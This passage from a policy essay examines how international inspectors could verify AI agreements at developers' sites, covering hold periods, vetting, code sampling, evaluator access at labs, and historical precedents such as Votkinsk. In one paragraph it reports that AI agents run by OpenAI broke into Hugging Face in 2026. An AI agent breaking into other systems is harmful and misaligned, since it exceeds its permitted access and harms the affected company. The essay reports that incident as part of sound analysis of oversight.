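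A hold of about a year therefore works well for the many small improvements that any good team would soon make. It gives much less protection to a rare, deep idea, so a host that has one would do better to keep inspectors from seeing it.

### When an agreement slows progress

The figures so far come from years of almost unrestricted competition, but the agreement that brings in the inspectors might deliberately slow progress. AI Frontiers expects inspections inside AI companies to be enough for "many years of delay". Under the *AI 2040 transparency plan*, a supplement to a scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow down, the two governments would limit the rate of algorithmic progress directly. If such limits work, there is much less reason to expect secrets to lose their value quickly.

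Suppose progress slows so that it takes four years to achieve what used to take one. Efficiency then multiplies by about 1.3 each year instead of 3, and a method that doubles efficiency is worth 30 months of the rival's progress. If rediscovery slows by the same factor, m rises from 7 months to 28. After the same 12-month hold, the chance that the rival still lacks the method is 65%, and the expected head start is about 20 months, up from 1.4.

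Part of that increase comes from measuring in months of progress, because each month now contains a quarter as much improvement while the leaked method still doubles the rival's efficiency. But the chance that the rival would learn something new from the leak has also risen, from 18% to 65%, whatever the unit. It is uncertain whether m would grow fourfold. A cap on large training runs slows experiments more than it slows thinking, so ideas that researchers can test on a few chips might still spread quickly. A ban on whole lines of research could have the opposite effect, because a state that obeyed it would not look for the forbidden method at all, and no hold would be long enough for the secret to lose its value.

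The simplest response is to lengthen the hold. Inspectors would have to wait 48 months instead of 12 to bring the chance back to 18%, and about 87 months (more than seven years) to bring the expected head start back to 1.4 months. Harack and colleagues judged isolation for years unworkable in most cases, and there is little reason to think that many qualified people would volunteer for seven years.

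Another reply is to show inspectors only older material. Time before an inspector sees a method counts as much as time afterwards, because the rival is searching for it throughout. If the code is already 24 months old, a 24-month hold gives the same total delay as a 48-month hold on new code, with half the burden on the inspector. But the inspecting party gets its answers late, because inspectors cannot tell from old code whether the host is breaking the rules now or whether the next run should go ahead. An agreed slowdown doesn't make this delay safer, because a state that cheats is not keeping to the slower pace.

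The hold could also end with an event instead of a date. An inspector might be released when somebody publishes the secret method or when a rival's product plainly uses it. This would spare inspectors a long wait over secrets that lose their value early. However, the parties would need to know which secrets the inspector had seen, and the host could keep an inspector for years by insisting that one of those secrets was still valuable. The hold would therefore also need a fixed maximum length.

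The *AI 2040 transparency plan* instead relies mainly on stopping developers from creating many new secrets, because it regards protecting algorithms against a determined state as extremely difficult. It therefore recommends publishing nearly all AI research. Its very rough guesses are that 67% of algorithmic progress would leak if research were public, 47% if researchers came and went while reports were edited, and 14% if researchers and auditors stayed on site with no outside communication. The plan does not estimate how quickly these leaks would happen and invites security experts to forecast it. That timing would be the most useful figure for setting a hold period, because a 14% leak in the first month is a failure of confinement, whereas the same leak after three years may be harmless.

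An agreement can keep a secret valuable for longer while reducing the damage if it leaks. If the rival is also under inspection and may not train above a certain size, it has fewer lawful uses for a stolen method. Its hidden projects would benefit most. *The Closing Window* warns that as training needs less compute, developers could eventually build dangerous models on small, unmonitored clusters. A leaked method would make this possible sooner, so the inspecting party has its own reason to want the host's secrets kept.

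### Secrets that age on other clocks

Several kinds of secret stay sensitive for reasons unrelated to the pace of AI research. A software vulnerability is dangerous until users install the fix, which may take days for a web browser and years for a factory machine that is hard to shut down. A hold could end soon after the fix is installed, if the host tells the inspectors when that happens. A customer's medical history can embarrass that person for life. A model's use in choosing military targets may stay sensitive for as long as the armed forces rely on the system, and the identity of an intelligence source may stay sensitive even longer. Inspectors would not accept a hold long enough to protect the last three, so the host has to keep them out of view.

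The table gives rough estimates. The figures for weights start from the lags of four to seven months. Those for small improvements start from m = 7 months, which gives a rival a 90% chance of finding a method within about 16 months. The other figures are judgements. The last column assumes that rediscovery slows as much as progress does.

| Secret | What ends its sensitivity | Estimated lifetime at the recent pace | Estimated lifetime at a quarter of the pace |
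|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The rival has an equally good model | 4–7 months; longer if the model is dangerous | 16–28 months; longer if the agreement forbids the model |
| Algorithmic secret: small improvement | The rival finds it or something better | 6–18 months | 2–6 years |
| Algorithmic secret: major new idea | The rival finds it or something better | 1 year to several years | Many years, perhaps as long as the agreement |
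| Training recipe | Newer recipes replace it | 3–12 months, apart from any lasting ideas in it | 1–4 years |
| Training data | The rival has data as good, or licences expire | 1–5 years | Similar or longer |
| Engineering documents | The hardware goes out of use | 2–5 years | Similar or longer |
| Abilities of an unreleased model | The developer releases it | Weeks to months | Until release, which the agreement may delay |
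| Vulnerabilities | Users install the repair | Days to years | No change |
| Security arrangements | The host changes them | Days for a password, years for a building | No change |
| Customer data | Often nothing during the person's life | Decades | No change |
| Military or intelligence uses | The system or source is no longer in use | 5–20 years or more | No change |

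## Choosing inspectors and limiting what they can see

When a secret would stay sensitive for longer than inspectors would agree to be held onsite, the host can protect it only by controlling who comes in and what they see. Inspectors who have seen less can also go home sooner. But a host can use the same controls to hide a violation, by rejecting every capable inspector or showing the team only harmless code.

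### Rival inspectors or international staff

When two states make an arms-control agreement, they nearly always inspect each other. *Who Watches?*, by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, covers 99 verification mechanisms in agreements made between 1959 and 2015. For 58 of the 61 mechanisms in bilateral agreements, each state sent its own inspectors to the other. In multilateral agreements, national inspectors handled only 53% of the mechanisms, while bodies set up by the treaty handled 26% and outside bodies handled 21%.

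Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, use the same database to argue for a new international inspectorate. Two states can manage mutual inspections, but hundreds of these pairings would be very hard to coordinate, and governments find it harder to dismiss a neutral body's findings as political. Chennery and colleagues would start with bilateral oversight of AI laboratories and build the international body in the meantime. The data can't show which approach is better, because they cover what states agreed to, not how often inspectors caught violations, and most of those inspectors were checking weapons or materials.

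An AI host has reason to prefer international inspectors to a rival's, mainly because of where a leak would go. A rival's inspectors report to the government the host fears most and may work for its intelligence service. International inspectors pose less of a risk, but they could still leak secrets to their home country or a future employer. The inspecting party has the opposite preference because it trusts its own people most.

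An international inspectorate is not necessarily neutral either. UNSCOM, the United Nations commission that inspected Iraq in the 1990s, borrowed many of its experts from governments. In early 1999, American newspapers reported that the United States had used the inspections to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. Later that year, the UN replaced UNSCOM with a commission whose inspectors were UN employees. An AI inspectorate could also employ its inspectors directly, although a government could still put pressure on an inspector's family.

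The Chemical Weapons Convention offers a compromise for challenge inspections. International staff carry out the inspection, and the accusing state may send an observer if the host agrees. In an AI inspection, the rival's observer could check that the team was free to choose which files it read, without reading any code. States seem to prefer neutral inspectors when one of them has accused another. Chennery and colleagues found that institutional bodies carried out 9 of 13 challenge mechanisms, but only 21% of all mechanisms. However, Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that states tend not to request challenge inspections when a great power backs the suspect. They propose that unusual computing activity trigger an inspection automatically, so that no government has to make the accusation.

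### Vetoes, vetting and skill

A host will want to reject inspectors it distrusts. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) sends each member state a list of proposed inspectors. The state has 30 days to reject any of them in writing, and those it rejects take no part in inspections there. Once the state receives notice of an inspection, it can no longer remove anyone from the team. Otherwise, a host with something to hide could delay an inspection by objecting to one inspector after another.

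A cap on the host's vetoes is necessary, but it leaves some risk on both sides. Suppose the inspecting party nominates 60 people, the host strikes 15, and the parties draw a team of six by lot from the other 45. If the host has failed to spot three spies among the 45, there is a 36% chance that at least one of them joins the team. A host that plans to cheat, meanwhile, would use its 15 vetoes to strike the best reviewers.

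American courts handle a similar dispute in patent cases when one company's experts need to read a competitor's source code. The federal court for the Northern District of California, which covers much of Silicon Valley, publishes a model protective order for such cases. Each side must tell the other who its experts are, where they work and who has paid them in recent years. The other side can object, but it must prove that the risk of harm outweighs the need for that expert. A treaty could put the same burden on the host after its free vetoes run out, if the parties can agree on who would judge the objections.

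Vetting may turn up a suspicious employer or an unexplained payment, but it cannot separate skill at reviewing code from skill at collecting secrets, because these are largely the same skill. To notice a forbidden training method, a reviewer has to know what ordinary training code looks like and see where the developer's code differs, and that difference may be the developer's best idea. A host might prefer generalists with a checklist, who would learn fewer secrets. But a developer could fool them more easily, so the inspecting party would have little reason to trust a report that found no violations.

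Good inspectors are also expensive. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put inspectors' pay at the OPCW and the International Atomic Energy Agency at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers on frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. They add that the OPCW's seven-year limit on service already drives experienced people away. A similar limit for AI inspectors would regularly put people who know several developers' methods on the job market.

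The parties could forbid inspectors to work for developers for some time after they leave the job. The Californian model order has a narrower ban, under which experts who read the code may not help write patent applications in the same field until two years after the case ends. A two-year ban on all industry work would be much more costly. Even an engineer at the bottom of the industry pay range would give up $740,000 by spending those two years on an inspector's top salary. An inspectorate would probably have to pay a good part of that to recruit anyone.

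### Showing less of the site

Before the host shows anyone its code, the parties should ask whether the rule requires it. Nuclear negotiators have avoided having to reveal some secrets by choosing what to count. *Menzingen Verification Experiment* (Podvig 2023) explains that the US–Russian treaty New START counted the warheads on deployed missiles and required no information about those in storage. In March 2023, the UN's disarmament research institute and its partners tested a related idea at a former air defence site in Switzerland. In their scenario, states had promised to remove all nuclear weapons from certain storage sites. Inspectors only had to confirm, partly by measuring radiation, that the objects they found were not nuclear weapons, and they could do this without learning how the host designs its warheads.

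A ban on all large training runs at a data centre would have the same advantage, but a ban on particular training methods would not.

The Chemical Weapons Convention has detailed rules on managed access for cases where inspectors do have to look. During a challenge inspection, the host may remove papers from offices, cover equipment and log off computers. It may limit the analysis of samples to whether listed chemicals are present. It can ask inspectors to choose a certain number of buildings instead of entering all of them, and in exceptional cases it can let only individual inspectors into part of the site. In return, the host must make every reasonable effort to show that whatever it has hidden is unrelated to the suspected violation, for example by lifting part of a cover or letting inspectors look into a room from the doorway. No state requested a challenge inspection in the Convention's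 first 25 years, so experience of these rules comes mostly from exercises.

An AI host could easily use some of these measures, such as replacing customers' names with codes and removing the purpose of a military job from the logs. Others, such as logging off the computers, would defeat the inspection. Chemical inspectors can do much of their work without the computers, but AI inspectors need to read what is on them. It's also hard to find an equivalent of lifting part of a cover, because an inspector who sees ten lines of a file learns little about the thousand that are hidden.

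The Convention's Confidentiality Annex governs how information is handled after inspectors have seen it. The OPCW must remove as little confidential information from a site as the work allows, and staff may see it only if they need it for their jobs. The state concerned gets at least 30 days' notice before an employee receives clearance to see confidential information about it. Staff sign secrecy agreements that last until five years after they leave. If an employee leaks confidential information, the head of the OPCW can impose penalties and, in serious cases, waive the person's immunity from prosecution, but the OPCW itself is not liable.

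Five years of secrecy would outlast the value of most small improvements in AI training. But a secrecy agreement deters only people who expect to be punished for breaking it, and a leak from memory is hard to prove. The Annex also offers the host no compensation, which a developer with billions of dollars at stake would probably demand.

### Inside the reading room

Patent courts' rules are the closest working precedent for showing code to an opponent. Under the Californian model order, the code stays at the office of its owner's lawyers or another agreed place, and the experts read it there during business hours. An AI host would do better to put the reading room at the developer's site, where inspectors can compare the code with the machines that run it.

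The computer in the room has no connection to the internet or other computers, and the experts may not copy code to any device. Parties often agree to disable its ports as well. The owner must still provide the code in searchable form, since nobody can review millions of lines by scrolling. An inspecting party would also worry that the host had altered the computer to hide files. The parties could buy several identical machines and let the inspectors choose one for the room and another to take apart.

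Litigants commonly ban phones and cameras from the room where experts review code, and they let the experts take notes but not copy out code. For AI inspectors, even notes without code are a security risk, so the host could require the notes to stay in the room, in a safe that neither side can open alone. Inspectors would still remember the general content of their notes, but not exact settings or long lists.

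The host may want to log every search an inspector runs and every file they open. The log would show which secrets the inspector had seen, which the parties need to know to end a hold early. But it would also show a cheating host what the inspector suspects. Under the model order, the owner may watch the experts only to make sure they do not copy the code. AI inspectors need similar protection, so the computer could keep an encrypted log that the parties open together when the inspection ends.

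Experts can ask for paper copies of limited portions of code that they need for court documents, but they may not print code to read it more comfortably. The owner can dispute the amount, and the two sides often agree on a cap in advance. A cap keeps an inspector from printing the whole codebase, but it does little to protect an algorithmic secret, which fits on one page. An inspector may also need that page to prove a violation.

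### Reading only part of the code

The host can also limit how much code each inspector reads. Suppose 2% of a program's modules (its separate files or units) contain evidence of a violation, and an inspector picks 50 modules at random from a very large set. Each has a 98% chance of being clean, so the chance of seeing at least one with evidence is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. With 150 modules, it is about 95%.

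These chances fall quickly if the violation takes up less of the code:

| Modules read | 2% hold the violation | 1% hold it | 0.1% hold it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 64% | 39% | 5% |
| 150 | 95% | 78% | 14% |
| 500 | Over 99.9% | 99% | 39% |
| 3,000 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 95% |

Code that starts a forbidden training run could be a single short module, so the right-hand column may be the realistic one. The table also assumes that inspectors always recognise a violation when they see it. If they recognise it only half the time, a violation in 2% of the modules is as hard to find as one in 1%, so inspectors need to check about 300 modules instead of 150 for a 95% chance of finding it.

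The same calculation applies to secrets. If 2% of the modules contain valuable methods, an inspector who reads 150 randomly chosen modules will see three that do, on average. Random sampling therefore lowers the host's risk only by also lowering the inspectors' chance of finding a violation, unless the violation is spread across more of the code than the secrets are.

The host must also be unable to change the code unnoticed after the draw. Before the draw, it could give the inspectors a hash of every module, a short fingerprint that no longer matches if anyone edits the file. The hashes reveal nothing useful about the contents, but they stop the host from moving a violation out of the chosen modules unnoticed. They don't help if the host may exclude some modules from the draw. A host that can withhold the most secret tenth of its code will put any violation there, and inspectors could read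 everything else without finding it. One answer is to let a smaller group of inspectors, under stricter confinement, sample the withheld part.

Splitting the code among inspectors keeps all of it under review while each person sees less. In the last section's example, an inspector who remembered ten small tricks could save a rival about 20 months. If five inspectors each saw two of the tricks, a leak by one would save about four months. But five inspectors from the same rival government can combine what they saw when they get home. Splitting works better with inspectors from different countries, who are less likely to all report to the same intelligence service.

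Dividing the code among inspectors also makes some violations harder to see. One module might set a training run at the permitted size, while another repeats the run 20 times and combines the results. Neither would look suspicious on its own. If three inspectors each read a random third of the code, the chance that one of them sees both modules is only about one in three. The inspectors could discuss their findings, but that would undo much of the protection. It may be enough to show every inspector an outline of how the modules connect and let one inspector read both modules in a suspicious pair.

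Short visits also limit what inspectors can see. In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI later let three outside researchers investigate. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the researchers had six days on site over three visits. There was so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they rated well below a human researcher's. Under a treaty that grants full access for a week, inspectors may have time to examine only a small sample.

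### The centre that read Huawei's code

Even full access to the source code may not show what the host's machines are running. Britain worked on this problem for years with Huawei, a Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment. In 2010 the company opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre in Banbury, England, to look for weaknesses in the products it sold to British network operators. Huawei owned the centre, paid for it and employed its staff, who held British security clearances.

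This arrangement kept the code on Huawei's premises, but it cast doubt on the reviewers' independence. In 2013 Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee criticised it as close to self-policing. The government then gave GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, a leading role in choosing the centre's senior staff. From 2014 an Oversight Board chaired by a British official supervised the work, and outside auditors checked that Huawei's headquarters did not interfere.

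The reviewers found serious and widespread faults in how Huawei wrote its software, according to the Board's 2019 report. One product contained 70 full copies of OpenSSL, a common encryption library, in four different versions, so an engineer who fixed a flaw in one copy could easily leave it in others. British officials did not believe the Chinese state had caused the faults, but code this untidy would make it easier to disguise a deliberate weakness as an accident.

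The centre read Huawei's source code but could not generally confirm that British networks used the same code. Network equipment runs compiled software, which a developer generates from the source code in a process called a build. Reviewers check that the two match by repeating the build and comparing the results. Huawei's build process was too complicated and inconsistent for the centre to do this reliably. The Board concluded that it could offer only limited assurance that Britain could manage the risks in the long term.

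AI inspectors would have the same difficulty, and a developer may change its training code every day. To address this, inspectors would need to watch the host build the software from files whose hashes they already hold and then load it onto the chips. This reveals few additional secrets because inspectors learn about the build process without having to read more of the code. The host must keep that process orderly enough to repeat, and a treaty should require this before the first inspectors arrive.

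### What AI developers have offered evaluators

In an essay on 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed to letting independent evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged the same month to match it. The developers choose these evaluators and no treaty is involved, so the terms show what a developer will reveal to outsiders it has some reason to trust, and inspectors from a rival government should expect to see less.

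According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), evaluators need expertise in testing frontier models and should hold no shares in the company they assess. On 15 October, Anthropic said it had begun giving "employee-like access" to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates such models. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors.

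News reports disagree about what METR may see. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* says that customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture are off limits. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* instead says that Anthropic may redact customer data, privileged information and certain architecture details from METR's publications. The difference matters for a treaty because inspectors who never see the architecture cannot leak it, but they also cannot check compliance with a rule about it. Inspectors who see it will still know an algorithmic secret when they leave, even if they may not publish it. Redactions can also leave readers with little to check. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from a separate assessment published in November, *Independent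 Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access for evaluators, and METR has the highest. NDTV reports that evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. A treaty could also use tiers, with few restrictions on inspectors who only count chips and strict ones on those who read code. It could not copy the publication rule, because a host whose approval was required could block a report of a violation.

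OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* include a secure on-site environment and cool-off periods. Depending on the assessment, evaluators may see source code, training data and saved versions of models, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

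Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed terms. OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. The team will work on site for six weeks from early December, with devices OpenAI provides. It will see a handful of models and selected safety tests, and OpenAI decides on any request for more. Transluce may not publish results about models OpenAI uses only internally, though a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings. Transluce describes this access as "not comparable" to an employee's.

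Other evaluators also face limits. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months inside OpenAI. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI can withhold information from them to protect its security or intellectual property, and that it chooses which employees they may speak to. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale objects that no evaluator can read the company's internal Slack messages, and adds that employees help outsiders find what they have missed. OpenAI replied that this kind of assessment has no standards yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the programme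 and the choice of evaluators but argues that the programme falls short of Altman's pledge.

One of Transluce's terms would suit a treaty well. Its evaluators will publish what access they requested, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected their conclusions. Treaty inspectors could give the inspecting party a similar list without revealing any secret. Finding nothing in 150 randomly chosen modules would mean much less if the host had excluded a tenth of its code from the selection.

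## Housing inspectors at the site

An inspector who reads code in a guarded room for 40 hours a week spends the other 128 hours elsewhere, and could pass on an algorithmic secret over a single dinner. If inspectors also eat, sleep and exercise at the site, they have few chances to meet anyone unobserved, and the host knows who has visited them.

Living at the site also keeps inspectors there around the clock. If they went back to a hotel every evening, a host could run a forbidden job overnight and remove it before they returned. Resident inspectors can check the machines at any hour and be present whenever the developer builds new software and loads it onto the chips.

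Housing inspectors at the site also makes a hold period more credible. The host cannot check whom inspectors meet if they serve the hold at home, even if they follow every rule. If they serve it in a guarded residence, both sides know the date they leave, and the host has good reason to believe they have not spoken privately to their government before then.

Living onsite cannot erase what inspectors have learned. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, an essay on arms control and AI, argues that the inspected state should be able to verify what a monitoring channel collected, kept and disclosed, because "trust the inspector" is "not a security architecture". A host cannot audit a human inspector's memory, but it can know where inspectors have been and whom they have met, and it can limit the number of months in which it depends on their word.

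### Missile inspectors at Votkinsk and Magna

The closest precedent comes from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, a chapter of the official American history, the hardest case was a factory at Votkinsk, about 1,000 kilometres north-east of Moscow. It had assembled the SS-20 missile, which the treaty banned, and still assembled the SS-25, which the treaty allowed. The two had similar first stages and left the factory in similar canisters on similar railcars. The clearest difference was the length of the second stage inside the canister, which was 2.87 metres for an SS-20 and 3.07 metres for an SS-25.

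The Americans therefore wanted to check every missile that came out. The treaty let each state post up to 30 inspectors at the gates of one factory, day and night, for up to 13 years. The Soviet inspectors went to a plant at Magna, Utah, which had made rocket motors for a banned American missile. Both teams, 24 Americans and 22 Soviets, arrived on 2 July 1988.

This arrangement was meant for continuous monitoring, not quarantine. The American inspectors lived near the gates because a missile might leave at any hour. They could not enter the factory and could look inside a missile's canister only eight times a year, so they learned little that the Soviet Union needed to keep from the United States. They could telephone their embassy at any time and went home without a waiting period.

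At first the Americans slept in a hotel in the town. Soviet escorts drove them 15 kilometres to the factory for each shift, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Initial Inspections at Votkinsk*. Each shift had a duty officer and three inspectors, and everyone worked in pairs. In April 1989 the team moved into a 2.5-acre compound (about one hectare), 50 yards from the factory's main exit. It had three two-storey dormitories, an office building with space for dining and recreation, a warehouse and a sauna. Soviet engineers built the compound, and the United States paid for it and flew in the furniture. An American contractor supplied 23 of the staff, including engineers, linguists, physician assistants and chefs, according to the Federation of American Scientists' text of the history.

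The treaty's inspection protocol, reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, allowed resident inspectors to travel up to 50 kilometres from the site, but only for leisure and with the escorts' permission. Phyllis Sanders, a nurse who began work at Votkinsk in February 1991, described the arrangement in a letter printed in the history, in a chapter also on the Federation's site. Residents had to ask 24 hours ahead to leave the compound. The hosts refused about as often as they agreed, and an escort always came along. Yet she called the posting "the adventure of all adventures", and wrote about dinners with Soviet officials and an Easter service in the local church. Many of her patients had only sports injuries.

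The Soviet inspectors in Utah lived more comfortably. Their apartment complex in West Jordan, about eight miles from the plant, cost $1.6 million according to the Federation of American Scientists, and had a clubhouse, a swimming pool and a tennis court. Local people invited the inspectors to clubs and sports events, and the Soviet team chief chose which invitations to accept. American escorts drove them there, and nobody could invite them to a private home. Officials at Votkinsk often asked how the Soviet team at Magna was being treated, so each government had a reason to treat the other's inspectors well. Two rivals that inspect each other's AI developers would have the same reason, but a host that sends no inspectors abroad would not.

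For the first 16 months, the two American commanders at Votkinsk alternated every three to four weeks. Soviet team leaders changed about every two months. One of them, Colonel Anatoly Samarin, had led four tours by May 1991, with eight to eleven months off between them. A six-month hold would have used up most of that time.

The worst dispute concerned CargoScan, an X-ray machine that measured a missile's second stage through the canister. Lifflander (2015), writing in *The Moscow Times*, calls the dispute "a rare low point". In February 1990 Soviet officials raised objections about X-ray safety, operating procedures and how the Americans stored the data. A missile left the factory on a railcar on 1 March, and both sides agreed to park it in a building inside the American compound. US inspectors watched it constantly until 9 March, when the Soviets took it away unscanned. The American commander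 had photographs taken and the canister opened for a visual check. Two more missiles left unscanned the same day. The US secretary of state protested to the Soviet foreign minister, experts from both sides spent five days at Votkinsk, and the machine was in use by the end of the month.

Because inspectors lived at the site, they could guard the railcar for eight days and see exactly when the host stopped cooperating. They could also tell their embassy immediately. AI inspectors might see a refusal just as clearly, but their communication restrictions would have to let them report it quickly.

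Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, counts the INF system among the strongest in nuclear arms control, with no known major failures. He also notes that states have accepted inspectors and their equipment close to sensitive information. Votkinsk supports this point by showing that thirty foreigners can live for years beside a rival's most sensitive plant, with escorts and few outings, and still do their job. But the Soviet Union never had to let them read its missile designs, so Votkinsk is poor evidence about how a host would treat inspectors who had seen such secrets.

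### Exam writers and a secret with an expiry date

China's university entrance exam, the gaokao, is the best-documented example of confinement that does aim to keep secret what people remember. Nearly 13 million people took it in 2026, and anyone who knew the questions early would have a large advantage. China Daily's *How the yearly gaokao papers are kept 'top secret'* (2023) describes the rules for the university and high-school teachers who write the exam. The authorities vet them, train them in keeping secrets and have them sign confidentiality agreements. Their only communication device is a constantly monitored landline, and jammers block mobile signals. Neither the writers nor the workers who print the papers can leave until the exam is over. Afterwards, the writers still need permission to publish anything about the exam.

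Reports differ on how long China confines the writers of its gaokao exam. According to the South China Morning Post's *Why armed China police and extraordinary security surround key national gaokao exam*, which cites the state broadcaster, the authorities choose the writers about three months ahead. They send them to isolated places such as military facilities or prisons, where the writers may call their families only on a supervised landline. *The gaokao effect* (Zhang, 2026) gives about a month. The figures may differ because the longer one starts from the writers' selection and includes training. South Korea also confines its exam writers, who hand over their phones and cannot contact friends or family for a month, according to the Asia Society's *South Korea's Life-Defining Exam*.

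Exam writers can go home once the students have seen the questions, because a leak can then do no harm. They know this date before they agree to come. There is no such date for inspectors who have seen AI code, so the two sides could argue over every inspector's release. If a rival needs seven months on average to find a method, for example, the hold-period formula gives an 18% chance that the rival still lacks it after a year.

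Exam writers also have nothing urgent to report, so the authorities can cut them off almost completely without making the exam any worse. An AI inspector, however, may need to report a violation. A single government employs the exam writers, owns the secret and can punish a leak in its own courts, whereas the host of an AI inspection would be confining people who work for someone else, possibly its main rival.

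The exams do show that experts will accept one to three months of strict isolation if they know when it will end. A treaty could give AI inspectors some of that certainty by setting the last day of the hold before they arrive. The host would then bear the risk that secret information is still sensitive when the hold ends.

### Choosing the house and its rules

The parties would first have to decide whether inspectors live inside the site, beside it, or several miles away. Quarters inside the developer's fence are easy to guard, but inspectors living there would meet engineers daily and could overhear their conversations in the corridors. A separate compound next to the fence, as at Votkinsk, avoids most of this contact and keeps inspectors within a few minutes of the machines. Housing several miles away, as at Magna, lets inspectors live more normally, but they need an escort to and from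 every shift. An inspector who wants to make a surprise check at night also has to request a car from the host, which alerts the host beforehand.

Many developers write their code in city offices, far from the data centre where it runs, and there may be no room for a compound next to an office tower. The parties could take over a small apartment building nearby, or put the reading room and the residence at the data centre and have the developer send its code there.

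Under the INF protocol, the host provided food, lodging, transport and medical care, and the inspecting state paid for all of it. The host could not enter the inspectors' quarters. A similar arrangement would suit AI inspections, with the host guarding the outer fence and the inspecting party managing everything inside it. Cooks and cleaners will overhear conversations. If the inspecting party brings its own, they have to live under the same restrictions as the inspectors. If the host supplies them, the inspectors should assume that some of them report to the host's intelligence service.

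Trips are harder to allow than they were at Votkinsk, where an escort mainly had to keep the inspectors from wandering off. An escort for AI inspectors has to prevent the handover of a folded note, or a conversation of three or four minutes, which is long enough to speak 500 words. Preventing either is nearly impossible in a market or a concert crowd. Walks in a forest or a day at a lake would be safer, especially if the whole team goes together and the host picks the place that morning. A treaty should guarantee a minimum number of outings a month, because otherwise a host annoyed by an inspector's questions could start refusing trips.

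Visits by family members create a similar problem. A partner who visits on weekends could memorize sensitive information and take it home. The host could have a monitor in the room during each visit, but most couples would find little comfort in such visits and could still exchange hints that a stranger would miss. Alternatively, partners could move in for the whole tour and live under the same rules as the inspectors. That would suit couples with portable jobs and no school-age children, but it would exclude many experienced engineers in their thirties and forties.

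An inspector may need several weeks to learn an unfamiliar codebase, so a one-month tour, like those of the American commanders at Votkinsk, would end at about the time the inspector could start useful work. But every extra month lets the inspector learn more secrets and makes friendships with the host's staff more likely. Six months seems a reasonable starting point, though no one has tested it.

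Inspectors on hold need to be housed separately from those who are still reading code. If the two groups ate together, one careless remark about this week's work would restart the hold for everyone who heard it. The second house could be away from the site, somewhere pleasant in a neutral country, run by the treaty's inspectorate and open to checks by the host. It should not be in the inspecting party's territory, because the host would then have to rely on its rival's guards.

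### How many people a site needs

Covering one post for all 168 hours of the week takes 4.2 people working 40 hours each, so ten posts need 42. If inspectors work for six months and then spend six months on hold before going home, there is one inspector on hold for every one on duty, so the site must house 84.

More generally, if D is the length of the tour, H the length of the hold and P the number of posts covered all week, then:

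number of inspectors = 4.2 × P × (1 + H/D)

The table gives the result for ten posts. The last column uses the 48-month hold that might be necessary if an agreement slowed AI progress to a quarter of its recent pace.

| Length of tour | 6-month hold | 12-month hold | 48-month hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 126 | 210 | 714 |
| 6 months | 84 | 126 | 378 |
| 12 months | 63 | 84 | 210 |

These numbers leave out sickness, training, support staff and time at home. If inspectors spend six months at home between tours, the figure rises from 84 to 126. A six-month hold is also rather weak protection, because under the same seven-month assumption there is a 42% chance that the rival still lacks a given method when the inspector is released.

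The International Atomic Energy Agency checks nuclear material in more than 180 states with only a few hundred inspectors. Four AI sites would need 336 people at 84 each, about as many inspectors as the agency has worldwide. Most of the agency's inspectors can move between facilities from week to week, but an AI inspector would have to stay with one host for a year.

Longer tours reduce the number of people but make the job harder to accept. A 12-month tour with a 12-month hold needs as many inspectors as six months of each, but keeps each of them away from home for two years.

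A better way to reduce staffing is to cover only the posts that need it around the clock, all week. Someone has to watch the gates, the cameras and the loading of new software at all hours, but that person doesn't need to read any code. Code readers can mostly keep office hours. If four of the ten posts are for watchers and six are for readers, the watchers' posts need 17 people and the readers' posts need six. Only the readers have to serve a hold, which adds another six people, for a total of 29 instead of 84. For this to work, either watchers must live apart from readers, which is more expensive, or readers must never discuss their work outside the reading room, which is hard to enforce.

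Readers could also spend their hold working as watchers at another of the host's sites, which would keep them occupied without exposing them to new secrets. If all six did this, the inspectorate would need only about 23 people per site.

### Strain, sympathy and pressure

Even 23 skilled people per site may be hard to find. Most would have to leave a good job and a family for a year, and the inspectorate would have to pay their full salaries throughout the hold. At $500,000 a year each, near the bottom of the pay range for senior frontier engineers, 84 inspectors would cost $42 million a year and 29 would cost $14.5 million. A state that believed its security depended on the agreement could afford either. But pay would not make up for a year away from their children. An inspectorate short of recruits would also be tempted to extend the tours of its existing inspectors, which would deter new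 applicants.

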